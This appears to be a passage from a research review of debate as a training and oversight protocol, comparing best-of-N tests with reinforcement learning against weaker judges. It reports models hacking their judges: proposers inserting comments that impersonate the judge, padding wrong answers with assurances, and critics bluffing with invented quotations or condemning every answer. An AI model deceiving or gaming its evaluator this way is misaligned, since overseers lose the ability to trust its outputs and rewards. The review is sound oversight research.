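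Judging accuracy would rank the two protocols in the opposite order. Suppose the judge accepts any answer that scores above 0.5. Without a critic, it judges B, C and D correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. With a critic, it rejects all four, and its accuracy drops to 50%. The critic makes the judge too harsh but improves its ranking of the answers, and best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking. Arcadia Alignment also makes the general point that the proposer can become more accurate without the judge becoming more accurate.

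### Results on 28 questions

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, as judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2). The team kept questions that Sonnet had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, so that the pools would contain both right and wrong answers. It told the critic to attack every answer and never concede, whereas the critic in Elasky's experiments could agree with the proposer.

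Selecting answers directly on the judge's score raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. On LiveCodeBench, selection with the same judge raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, as in the example without a critic.

Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F-Lean, where the proposer won less often but was more accurate. The team found similar patterns with two other proposers, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12B. They also held broadly on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. (A rebuttal by the proposer brought further gains on two of the three benchmarks, while selecting harsher critiques had no clear overall effect.)

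One published debate shows how a critique can change the judge's score. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with $N$ arms of length $M$. Sonnet guessed a formula that fitted the sample case and submitted it. According to one critique, the formula matched several small cases, apparently by accident. The judge still gave the answer a score of 0.59. According to another critique, the formula gives 6 for two arms of length one, where the correct value is 4. With this critique, the score was zero.

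The formula does fail in that case, but the correct value is 5. The first step reaches one end of the star, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critic led the judge to the right verdict with a miscalculated counterexample. A judge that had worked through the case would have caught the error, but this one had to answer in a single word, with no room to calculate. It might have been just as likely to accept a false counterexample to a correct program.

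### Is the critic just extra computation?

A debate gives the judge more text from a strong model, so the benefit might come mostly from the extra computation rather than the criticism. To check, the team had Sonnet write new answers with a thinking budget as large as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. The longer thinking made the proposer more accurate on all three benchmarks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on miniF2F-Lean.

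This control matches the length of a single debate, but the procedure uses 50 critiques of each answer. Even when the critic makes no selection, the answer's value is the average of 50 readings by the judge, compared with one reading in the condition without a critic. A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post separates the effects of averaging and choosing the strongest critique, and reports that averaging accounts for most of the gain from additional critiques.

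Training usually scores an answer using one critique at a time, so the reward is much noisier than an average over 50. If this noise is random, it should mostly slow training, as Rad's team showed for random errors in general. The averaged scores may therefore predict the direction of training better than its speed.

### The proposer's accuracy instead of the judge's

Debate experiments in 2024 had already used best-of-N, but they used it to select speeches. Khan and colleagues put a placeholder in the opponent's turn while choosing among drafts, and Kenton and colleagues had a language model pick the most persuasive argument. Both teams then measured the judge's accuracy, and selection barely changed it in Kenton's experiments.

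Neither experiment could show whether selection makes a proposer more accurate, because the experimenters assigned the answers, as Arnesen's team did in self-play. In the nested procedure, the proposer writes its own answers, so selection can replace a right answer with a wrong one, or the reverse. The proposer's accuracy is therefore much closer to training value, since it is calculated with the formula for $V(P)$, using selection in place of training.

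### How much pressure selection can apply

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-10 selection can be used to judge a protocol because it acts directly on the outputs, while a single step of reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly. The two use about as many samples, but nobody would judge a protocol by one training step. Selection raised the win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one training step would, and was strong enough to lower accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

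It is still mild compared with a long training run. Gao and colleagues give the distance that best-of-$n$ moves a model as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=10$ this is 1.4, whereas their largest experiment, with $n=60{,}000$, reached about 10. If adding a critic delays judge hacking without preventing it, best-of-10 may stop before the hacking begins. Arcadia Alignment notes that some accuracy curves with a critic were already starting to bend downwards.

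Best-of-$n$ also cannot make any kind of answer more than $n$ times as common as it was. If 2% of a model's answers contain a certain trick and the judge always prefers them, best-of-10 raises their share to 18%. Training can raise the share much more. In Siegel and colleagues' runs without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. For best-of-10 to reach 90%, about a fifth of the starting model's answers would already have had to contain such comments.

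Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so a trick selected on one question cannot spread to others as it can in training. Arcadia Alignment warns that training might therefore favour "universal" judge hacking, which works on almost any question. Impersonating the judge looks like such a trick, since it doesn't depend on the mathematics.

Razin's team showed that the speed of training also depends on how far apart the judge's scores are, while best-of-N uses only their order. Suppose a harsh critic lowered the scores to 0.02 for right answers and 0.01 for wrong ones. The protocol would still do very well in a best-of-N test. But if the training reward were the average of eight yes-or-no votes drawn with those probabilities, about 85% of the right answers and 92% of the wrong ones would earn zero, and the model would learn slowly.

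### Costs and practical limits

The full procedure is cheap compared with training a frontier model, but it can cost much more than training a small open-weight model. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, each question takes about 52,500 calls to the debaters and costs about $500 for Sonnet's output and $3 for the judging, so 28 questions cost about $14,000. Without rebuttals, each question takes only 2,550 calls.

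The team turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for mistakes while writing its critique. It often raised several false objections before it found a real one, and the team suspects that this made the judge distrust the real one too. A critic that could reason first might be more useful than these results suggest.

The judge's one-word answers were also a compromise. They give a precise probability with little compute, while a judge that reasons before answering has to be sampled repeatedly, and many answers get the same score. On LiveCodeBench, the team tried a reasoning judge with eight samples per debate. The only large change was that the proposer became more accurate without a critic. The team still counts the one-word judge as a limitation, since developers would probably train with a judge that reasons.

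The number of questions limits the results more than the number of samples does. LiveCodeBench contributed only ten, so if one question went from always wrong to always right, average accuracy would rise by ten points. Fifty answers per question give a good estimate for that question but little information about other programming problems. The team also did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

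### No direct comparison with training yet

Arcadia Alignment intends to compare its measure with full training runs, but no such comparison appears to have been published by October 2026. The comparison would need to use the same models, judge and questions for best-of-N and training, and enough protocols to show whether the two methods rank them in the same order. Siegel and colleagues cite the study as a proxy for debate training but did not test the proxy.

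Their training runs nevertheless provide some indirect evidence. Like the best-of-N results, they suggest that a model can learn to exploit an unaided judge and that a critic can reduce this. The two sets of results seem to differ on what kind of critic is needed. In the best-of-N experiments, a critic that was only prompted was enough to improve the proposer's accuracy. In preliminary runs by Siegel's team, training with a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than training without one, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The paper gives few details of those runs, which also used different models and tasks, so the difference may have another cause.

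If a critic needs training to be useful, a best-of-N test could also rule out good protocols. A protocol may fail with an untrained critic that can't find the proposer's mistakes, but succeed after the critic has learned to find them. Selecting the best of 50 critiques doesn't help if none of the 50 identifies the mistake. Such a protocol would be an exception to Arcadia Alignment's view that success under best-of-N is necessary, though not sufficient, for success in reinforcement learning.

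## Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge, with and without a critic

In 2026 two groups trained a proposer directly on a judge's verdicts and tracked the proposer's true accuracy during training. Both used mathematics problems and a frozen judge, ran training with and without a critic, and trained another copy of the model on the answer key (RLVR) as an approximate upper limit. In both studies, adding a critic to a weaker judge produced a more accurate proposer. One group found that the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, but the other found that the verdicts deteriorated while the proposer kept improving.

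### Gemini models and competition mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a private set of problems similar to those in AIME and held back half of them for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below the judge's solve rate and overtook it after a little training.

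The judge had to rule only on whether the final answer was correct, even when the reasoning was poor. This is harder than checking a proof, because the answer may still be right when the critic points out a bad step, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out.

In the debate runs, a single model learned both roles. For each problem, the training procedure worked like this:

1. Pick one turn at random, either the solution or the critique.
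2. If it is the critique, sample one solution and keep it fixed.
3. Sample several versions of the chosen turn and complete the debate for each.
4. Collect the judge's votes and update the model on the chosen turn only.

About half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and the other half trained the critic. The team capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized the critic for going over. Both roles could reason privately at any length.

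### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton's team treated each verdict as a prediction about whether the final answer was right. Let $R_+$ be the number of right answers that the judge accepts and $R_-$ the number it rejects. Let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the same two numbers for wrong answers. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{R_+W_--R_-W_+}{\sqrt{(R_++R_-)(W_++W_-)(R_++W_+)(R_-+W_-)}}.$$

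The four sums under the root count the right, wrong, accepted and rejected answers. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The team chose it because it detects both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and is less sensitive than accuracy to how many answers are right. They define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training.

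Take 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. A judge accepts 630 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{630\cdot210-70\cdot90}{\sqrt{700\cdot300\cdot720\cdot280}}=\frac{126{,}000}{205{,}757}\approx0.61.$$

The next table uses invented numbers to compare this judge with two possible failure cases. In the first, the proposer has learned to write answers that the judge accepts whether or not they are right. In the second, the critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject almost every answer.

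| | At the start | Fooled by the proposer | Swayed by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 630 of 700 | 693 of 700 | 210 of 700 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 of 300 | 270 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Proposer's mean reward | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Judging accuracy | 84% | 72% | 50% |
| Youden's $J$ | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The judge swayed by the critic scores far worse on judging accuracy than the judge fooled by the proposer. However, the swayed judge scores slightly better on MCC and much better on $J$.

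MCC is closely related to the strength of the training signal. If $s$ is the share of answers that are right and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{MCC}=J\,\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

When each reward is a single yes-or-no verdict, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Rad's team showed that under GRPO, the expected advantage of a right answer is higher than that of a wrong answer by $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. MCC is this gap multiplied by $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, a factor that is largest when half the answers are right.

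The match fails when MCC pools answers to different questions, because training compares answers to the same question. A judge might accept every answer to an easy question and reject every answer to a hard one. If the two kinds of question are equally common, and the model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, this judge also has an MCC of 0.61. But the model learns nothing, because every answer to a given question gets the same verdict. A steady MCC is therefore good evidence that the proposer hasn't fooled the judge, but it doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

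### What happened with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose, and true accuracy declined after an early peak. With a critic, MCC held for much longer, the reward rose less, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Averaged over the runs, validation accuracy at the peak was:

| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
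| Judge alone | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge and critic | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx45\%.$$

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that two points is a small gain and consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so may train for too long. Without a critic, that produces a worse model than the peak figure suggests, whereas the debate-trained model stays close to its best. If these curves are typical, comparing peaks therefore understates the critic's practical benefit.

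The transcripts give some idea of how the judge failed. One problem concerns a boss who adds nine numbered letters to a pile over the course of a day, and a secretary who always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible afterwards. Late in training without a critic, the proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, and that letter 9 always comes next. That gives $2^7=128$ orders. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and the total is

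$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom7k(k+2)=704.$$

The proposer surrounded its mistake with assurances that the answer was correct. The judge repeated the faulty argument step by step and accepted it. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the answers it was reading must have caused the decline.

In a debate from late in training, the proposer had to minimize an expression that depended on the roots of a cubic equation. It found the condition for the cubic's derivative to have real roots and wrongly assumed that this guaranteed three real roots for the cubic. The critic correctly replied, within its 100-word limit, that the cubic has only one real root at the claimed minimum, and the judge rejected the answer. Other critiques were weaker. The critic often complained about ambiguous wording in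 the problem, which sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

The team also found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. The difference between training and validation reward was much larger under RLVR than under either judge-based protocol, and cutting the training set to a fifth widened it. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set might teach the model a habit that affects its answers to many others.

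### How firm is the two-point lead?

Kenton's team put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, treating every answer as an independent trial. The team warns that this figure is overconfident, because the model answers each question several times and those answers tend to be right or wrong together. How overconfident it is depends on how strongly the answers are correlated. If the correlation cut the effective sample to a quarter, the standard errors would double and the probability would fall to about 93%.

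The calculation also pools different runs. The figure without a critic comes from three runs with different random seeds. The debate figure comes from four runs, three with different word limits and one with a different critic prompt. RLVR had a single run. The team reports that the debate runs varied about as much as the others, but the probability does not account for variation between runs.

The choice of peaks may also favour debate. For each run, the team picked the stretch of training with the best validation results and reported the accuracy from those same results. This slightly exaggerates every peak, because the best results are partly due to luck. A run that plateaus has more chances for a lucky result than one that rises and falls.

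The published intervals imply roughly 1,600 answers per debate run and 3,200 per run without a critic. If a debate run had ten equally good stretches to choose from, picking the best would overstate its accuracy by about 1.6 points on average. If a run without a critic had three, picking the best would overstate its accuracy by about 0.7 points. On those guesses, nearly one point of debate's 2.1-point lead would come from picking the best stretches. The effect would be smaller if the team tested the same questions in each stretch, because the stretches would then have much of their random error in common.

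The 45% figure is even less certain, because it is the ratio of two small differences. A rough calculation from the same intervals, still treating all answers as independent, gives a range of about 17% to 74%. The critic probably recovered part of the gap, but the figure is too uncertain to rank this protocol against others.

None of this affects the finding that training without a critic eventually damages the model. The damage coincided with a falling MCC and obvious changes in the proposer's answers.

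### Slower hacking or slower learning?

A more serious problem for the comparison is that the proposer trained more slowly in debate. Debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of runs without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. If each update moved the proposer a quarter as far, the end of a debate run would be equivalent to 25% of the way through a run without a critic. If halving the batch also halved the proposer's share of each update, it would be equivalent to 12.5% of the way through.

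Without a critic, the proposer was habitually impersonating the judge or critic by the 30% point. By this estimate, the debate runs stopped before the proposer had received that much training, so the absence of impersonation at the end of debate training is only weak evidence that the critic prevented it. The paper reports no run without a critic at the lower learning rate.

The accuracy curves are harder to explain this way. With debate, accuracy rose higher than in ordinary training, levelled off around 40% of the way through, and held for the remaining 60%. If debate only slowed ordinary training down, accuracy should have peaked at the same height and started falling well before the end.

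The team also tested whether the proposer and critic were still learning by matching each one, at every stage of training, against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Later proposers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. Training was therefore fast enough to change both roles noticeably, and the plateau seems to reflect some kind of balance between them. However, a small learning rate can also cause a plateau by making further progress too slow to detect.

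A lower learning rate could itself raise the peak, for instance by making the updates less erratic. Slower learning probably explains much of the delay in hacking, but not the whole difference between the curves. The obvious control is to train without a critic at a quarter of the learning rate and half the batch size, for long enough to see whether accuracy still collapses. Another option is to plot accuracy against the KL divergence from the starting model, as Gao's team did, to compare both protocols after the same amount of change.

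### Qwen debaters with a Llama judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues, published in July 2026. Wells's team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, as both proposer and critic. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the untrained Qwen model in a second. The problems came from levels 4 and 5 of MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens, including private reasoning.

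The team compared four kinds of training. Two had no critic: RLVR and a form of consultancy in which the judge marked the proposer's solution. The other two were debates, one ending after the critique and the other adding a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. Each training step used 64 problems with eight debates on each, and the algorithm compared proposers only with proposers and critics only with critics. A run of 100 steps cost roughly $250, far less than training a Gemini model, but the team reported results from only one random seed.

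With the Llama judge, accuracy rose under all four protocols, and both forms of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR, as the team had expected. With the Qwen judge, the protocols' results were hard to tell apart. That judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps a judge only when the critic classifies answers better than the judge already does.

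But in the longer debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in forceful language, and the judge usually accepted the criticism. The same thing happened more slowly and mildly with the Qwen judge. The proposer still kept getting more accurate, which is possible as long as right answers earn more reward than wrong ones.

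Wells's team spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy, which could account for some of debate's lead in accuracy. They also didn't run a control with a fixed critic, so the experiment doesn't show that training the critic helped.

The choice of model and dataset is also a concern. Gupta and Joshi review experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model related to Wells's debaters, gained 21.4 percentage points on a subset of MATH after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points on correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B, which is from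 the same family as Wells's debaters.

However, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found only marginal gains of this kind in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Wells's model is also instruction-tuned. Contamination would affect all four of Wells's protocols, so it gives more reason to doubt the size of the gains than the ranking of the protocols. Training a copy of Wells's model on random rewards would show how much of the improvement came from the judge.

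### Why did one judge hold up and the other fail?

| | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Similar to AIME | MATH, levels 4 and 5 |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, then fell | Rose, but less than in debate with the Llama judge |
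| Accuracy with a critic | Rose higher, then held | Rose |
| Judge's reliability in debate | Held for much longer | Fell, as it rejected more right answers |

The two teams used different measures, but that probably explains little of the contrast. Wells's team tracked judging accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matched the truth. In the invented example, the judge swayed by the critic scores well below the one fooled by the proposer on accuracy, but about the same on MCC. But as the critic makes the judge too harsh, both measures fall from their starting values by about the same amount. The Llama judge did get worse, since it was responding to the critic's tone.

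Kenton's team attribute the difference largely to the task. They believe Wells's team had to restrict their models' reasoning to leave room for improvement, because the models could already solve and check most MATH problems. An easy task could plausibly encourage a critic to be dishonest. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that wins only against wrong ones earns an average reward of 0.05, and it has to attack right answers to earn more. In the Gemini runs, more than a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so an honest critic could earn far more reward.

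The limit on reasoning may also have affected what the proposer learned. A model that runs out of space can raise its accuracy by writing more concisely, without getting better at mathematics. Even a weak judge can reward this, because unfinished solutions are easy to recognize. This could help explain why the proposer's accuracy kept rising while the judge's verdicts got worse.

Restrictions in the training set-up can affect whether hacking appears. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate an earlier experiment in which training made answers more convincing without making them more correct. In a more realistic set-up, where the model could see enough of the input to answer properly, the hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%. The researchers then cut the input short again but kept their other changes.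 Accuracy barely improved, but the hacking didn't return, so the missing text alone had not been enough to cause it.

An easy task can't be the full explanation, because the critics in the Gemini experiments misbehaved too. In preliminary runs without word limits, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The word limit on critiques is therefore the best-supported explanation for why accuracy didn't collapse in the main runs. Wells's critics could write several times as much. The evidence is limited, though, because Kenton, Janzer and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary runs, and Wells's team did not test shorter critiques.

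Wells's team put part of the blame on the critic speaking last. Speaking last may well help the critic in both studies, but it doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because the critic also spoke last in the Gemini debates.

A stronger judge is probably harder for a critic to mislead. The Qwen judge gave in to the critic more slowly than the Llama judge, with everything else the same. When Kenton's team weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than fifty words, critics began bluffing and easily swayed it. The standard Gemini judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself and worked through the arguments in detail, so it had some basis for dismissing an empty objection.

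The two studies also differ in training length, algorithm, prompts and model family, and Kenton's team updated all of the model's weights. Wells's experiment used only one seed, and no run has combined features of the two set-ups, so nobody can yet say how much each factor matters. The factors most likely to matter are a short limit on critiques and a judge able to check them.

### Would judging accuracy have predicted these results?

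The clearest case is Wells's Qwen judge, which was nearly perfect at the start. A test of judging accuracy on the untrained models would have shown little room for a critic to help, and the protocols then differed little after training. The two rankings agree, but this is unsurprising because when the verdicts are almost always right, every protocol provides nearly the same reward as the answer key.

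The Llama judge is a harder case. Wells's team plot its accuracy over training but do not state a starting value in their text. No starting value would have predicted the decline after step 50. Accuracy measured during the decline would have made the protocol look like it was failing while the proposer was still improving.

For the Gemini runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues likewise show MCC only as a curve. The percentages they state, 65.6% and 66.7%, measure how well the judge *solves* problems and apply equally to training with and without a critic, so they can't be used to rank the two. The team thinks debate's main benefit emerges during training, as the unaided judge gets worse and the assisted judge does not. If that is right, two protocols could start with the same judging accuracy and still train very different models.

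### Attempts by other groups

No independent replication of either study appears to have been published by October 2026. The nearest thing is a negative result for a different protocol. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on *prover–estimator debate*, which works as follows:

1. The prover claims that a particular answer is right and divides the claim into smaller claims.
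2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them, ideally the one where the estimator is most mistaken, and divides it again.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a stronger model checks it.

In theory, this stops a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw in a part of the argument that is too hard to check. Guan and Hou used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset from the earlier debate experiments. They trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers. They report that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or ended up playing uninformatively.

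Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, because training may not find an honest strategy even when it is the best one in theory. That is a fair warning for any debate protocol, but their experiment is a weak test of it. A model with one billion parameters had to break down claims about passages thousands of words long. Training lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, for a maximum of 20 updates. The untrained estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The experiment also relied on true labels from a stronger model, which neither Kenton's nor Wells's team allowed in debate training.

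### Does it matter if the critic misleads the judge?

Kenton's and Wells's teams interpret the critic's bad behaviour differently. In their blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's side as strongly as possible, guilty or not. Developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer, so an unfair critic does no direct harm to users. It may even be useful, because the proposer must write a solution that withstands unfair attacks as well as fair ones. Wells's results offer some support for this view, since the proposer in that work improved while the critic was making unfounded accusations.

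Wells's team acknowledge the argument but think the critic's behaviour may be their most important finding. They see it as a flaw in the protocol itself. The critic always gains from a rejection and never from being honest, so they expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks.

Even if developers care only about the proposer, training can tolerate only so much misleading by the critic. A critic that wins every debate gives the proposer nothing to learn from, and one that defeats right answers more often than wrong ones pushes the proposer towards wrong answers. The collapse in the preliminary Gemini runs shows that an unrestrained critic can do real damage. Wells's critic had not reached that point when the runs ended, but it might have with longer training.

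Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limits on the critic could be suppressing useful criticism along with the bluster. A critic with 100 words can point out a wrong root but may not be able to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof. As the proposer improves, its remaining mistakes are likely to take longer to explain, so a limit that works early in training might hold the proposer back later. This may be one reason debate levelled off below RLVR, though the team doesn't know the cause.

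The lawyer comparison also depends on the critic and the proposer being separate, but in both studies they are the same model with different prompts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the main reason to use debate is that a model rewarded for exploiting mistakes in supervision may generally start to act as if the ends justify the means. When a bluffing critic persuades the judge, training rewards that kind of exploitation. The developer then deploys the same weights, so the model keeps what it learned from writing the critic's text even if that text is discarded.

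Neither group tested whether this happens. Higher scores on mathematics problems don't rule it out, since a model can solve more of them and still become less scrupulous elsewhere. Giving the critic its own weights would avoid most of the risk, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that it would double the memory needed for training. A less demanding first step would be to compare the proposers from debate and RLVR training on tasks outside mathematics where a model can gain by cheating. If the debate-trained model cheated more, a misleading critic would matter even when the proposer's answers improved.

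## Protocol features whose value differs between judging and training

A developer who has chosen debate still has to decide details such as whether the proposer may reply to the critic, how long a critique may be and what instructions each model gets. Testing these choices on fixed models takes much less compute than training with every version, but it helps only if the version that gives the most accurate verdicts also trains the best model. Few features have been tested both ways, and no two studies share the same models, task and judge. In the table, "same order" means that the version with the highest judging accuracy also gave the best results in training (or best-of-N selection).

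| Feature | Effect on judging accuracy | Effect under best-of-N or training | Reading | Obstacles to a firm reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal by the proposer | None detectable | Best-of-N: better on code and grid puzzles, worse on Lean proofs. Training: better with a weakened judge, no different with the standard one | Unclear | Different tasks and judges; preliminary runs with the standard judge |
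| Training the critic | Trained debaters raised it by 4 points | Best-of-N: no clear gain. Training: fixed critics did no better than no critic | Same order in training, unclear under best-of-N | Hidden stories in one case, mathematics in the other; no figures for fixed critics |
| Two answers side by side | Higher with opposing assigned answers; no gain, or a loss, with two free attempts | Faster judge hacking | Reversed for assigned answers, same order for free attempts | Different tasks; forced choice in training only |
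| Solutions in short numbered steps | No data | Lower peak, faster decline | Unclear | No judging test |
| Longer critiques | No separate test | Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate | Unclear | No judging test of length alone |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | Changed debate's lead on one pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points | No data | Unclear | No training run with a second wording |
| Wording of the debaters' prompts | Large effect on behaviour before training | Most of the effect disappeared | Unclear | One study, with prompts as the only source of bad intent |

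### Rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a short version in which the judge read only the answer and the critic's opening. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with both versions 94 to 99% of the time, and neither version was detectably better. The larger Qwen pair had a macro-F1 of 0.846 with the short version and 0.833 with the full debate.

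Arnesen and colleagues found much the same with trained models. They trained a separate model for one-turn debates, which allow no replies, and the judge was as accurate as in two-turn debates.

On this evidence, a developer would drop the rebuttal to save computation. Elasky's team recommend the short version for labelling answers but not for training, where the extra speeches might give the model more varied debates to learn from.

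In the Gemini training runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that the value of a rebuttal depended on the judge. With the standard judge, a rebuttal showed no advantage in preliminary runs. With the weakened judge, which could not reason privately, debate with a rebuttal did best on both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems, followed by debate without a rebuttal and then training without a critic. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

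The rebuttal had this effect even though it cut the proposer's first answers from half of each training batch to about a third.

The difference between judging and training may arise because untrained critics leave little to rebut. A rebuttal is most useful when the critic has unfairly attacked a right answer, but in Elasky's debates, critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers. The critics who trained against the weakened judge, however, learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them.

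Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that a rebuttal persuades the judge to accept half of the right answers that the critic had discredited. If an untrained critic discredits 4% of right answers, adding the rebuttal raises judging accuracy by one percentage point, a gain too small to detect in most experiments. If a trained critic discredits 40%, the same rebuttal raises judging accuracy by ten percentage points and Youden's $J$ by 0.20.

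In its rebuttals, the proposer used bold and capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge nevertheless seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. Kenton's team treat this as a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

Rebuttals can also help a proposer defend wrong answers, which may have happened in one of the best-of-N experiments. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal made the proposer more accurate on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but less accurate on miniF2F-Lean, where it also raised the proposer's win rate more than on the other two. The post doesn't explain the exception, but one possible reason is that arguments about Lean proofs often depend on whether a lemma exists in the Lean library and exactly what it states. Under the prompt, the proposer could not concede and had to answer such objections by giving the lemma's name and form, which the judge had no way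 to look up. In an argument about a program, the proposer can at least trace the disputed input line by line, which gives the judge something to check.

Who speaks last may also matter. In the version Kenton's team used, the proposer speaks last. Wells's team trained their Qwen model with longer debates in which the critic answered the rebuttal, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. Adding a round can therefore change the protocol in two quite different ways, depending on whether the proposer or the critic speaks last.

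### Training the critic

Arnesen's debaters, trained through self-play, made the judge 4 points more accurate than untrained debaters did, which gave a modest reason to expect that training a critic would help. Arcadia Alignment found no such benefit under best-of-N. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed the proposer's average accuracy on any benchmark, compared with using an ordinary prompted critic.

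The test could easily have missed a small benefit. Mild selection of critiques hardly changes the ranking of the answers, so it can't change the proposer's accuracy by much. Strong selection can change the ranking, but the estimate then depends on a few extreme critiques from a pool of fifty, which makes it noisy. Mild selection of answers also leaves little room for improvement, however good the critic is. The confidence intervals are wide enough that critic selection might help, harm or make no difference.

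The effect of selecting harsher critiques also varied by question, which averages don't show. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, it made the proposer more accurate, apparently because the harsher critiques were more likely to contain a working counterexample. On another question, it made the proposer less accurate, and even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample.

The program in that case had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a required output. Its search method works only if the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. The critic identified this possible flaw and tried an example in which one machine makes 2 units for a price of 3 and the other makes 3 units for a price of 4. For a required output of 6, it miscalculated one of the costs and concluded that the program handled the example correctly. An output of 9 would have given a counterexample,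 because the program returns a cost of 13 when three machines of the second kind cost only 12. When no critique contains a proof, selecting for low scores may favour critiques that sound damning, and those can lower the scores of right answers as much as those of wrong ones.

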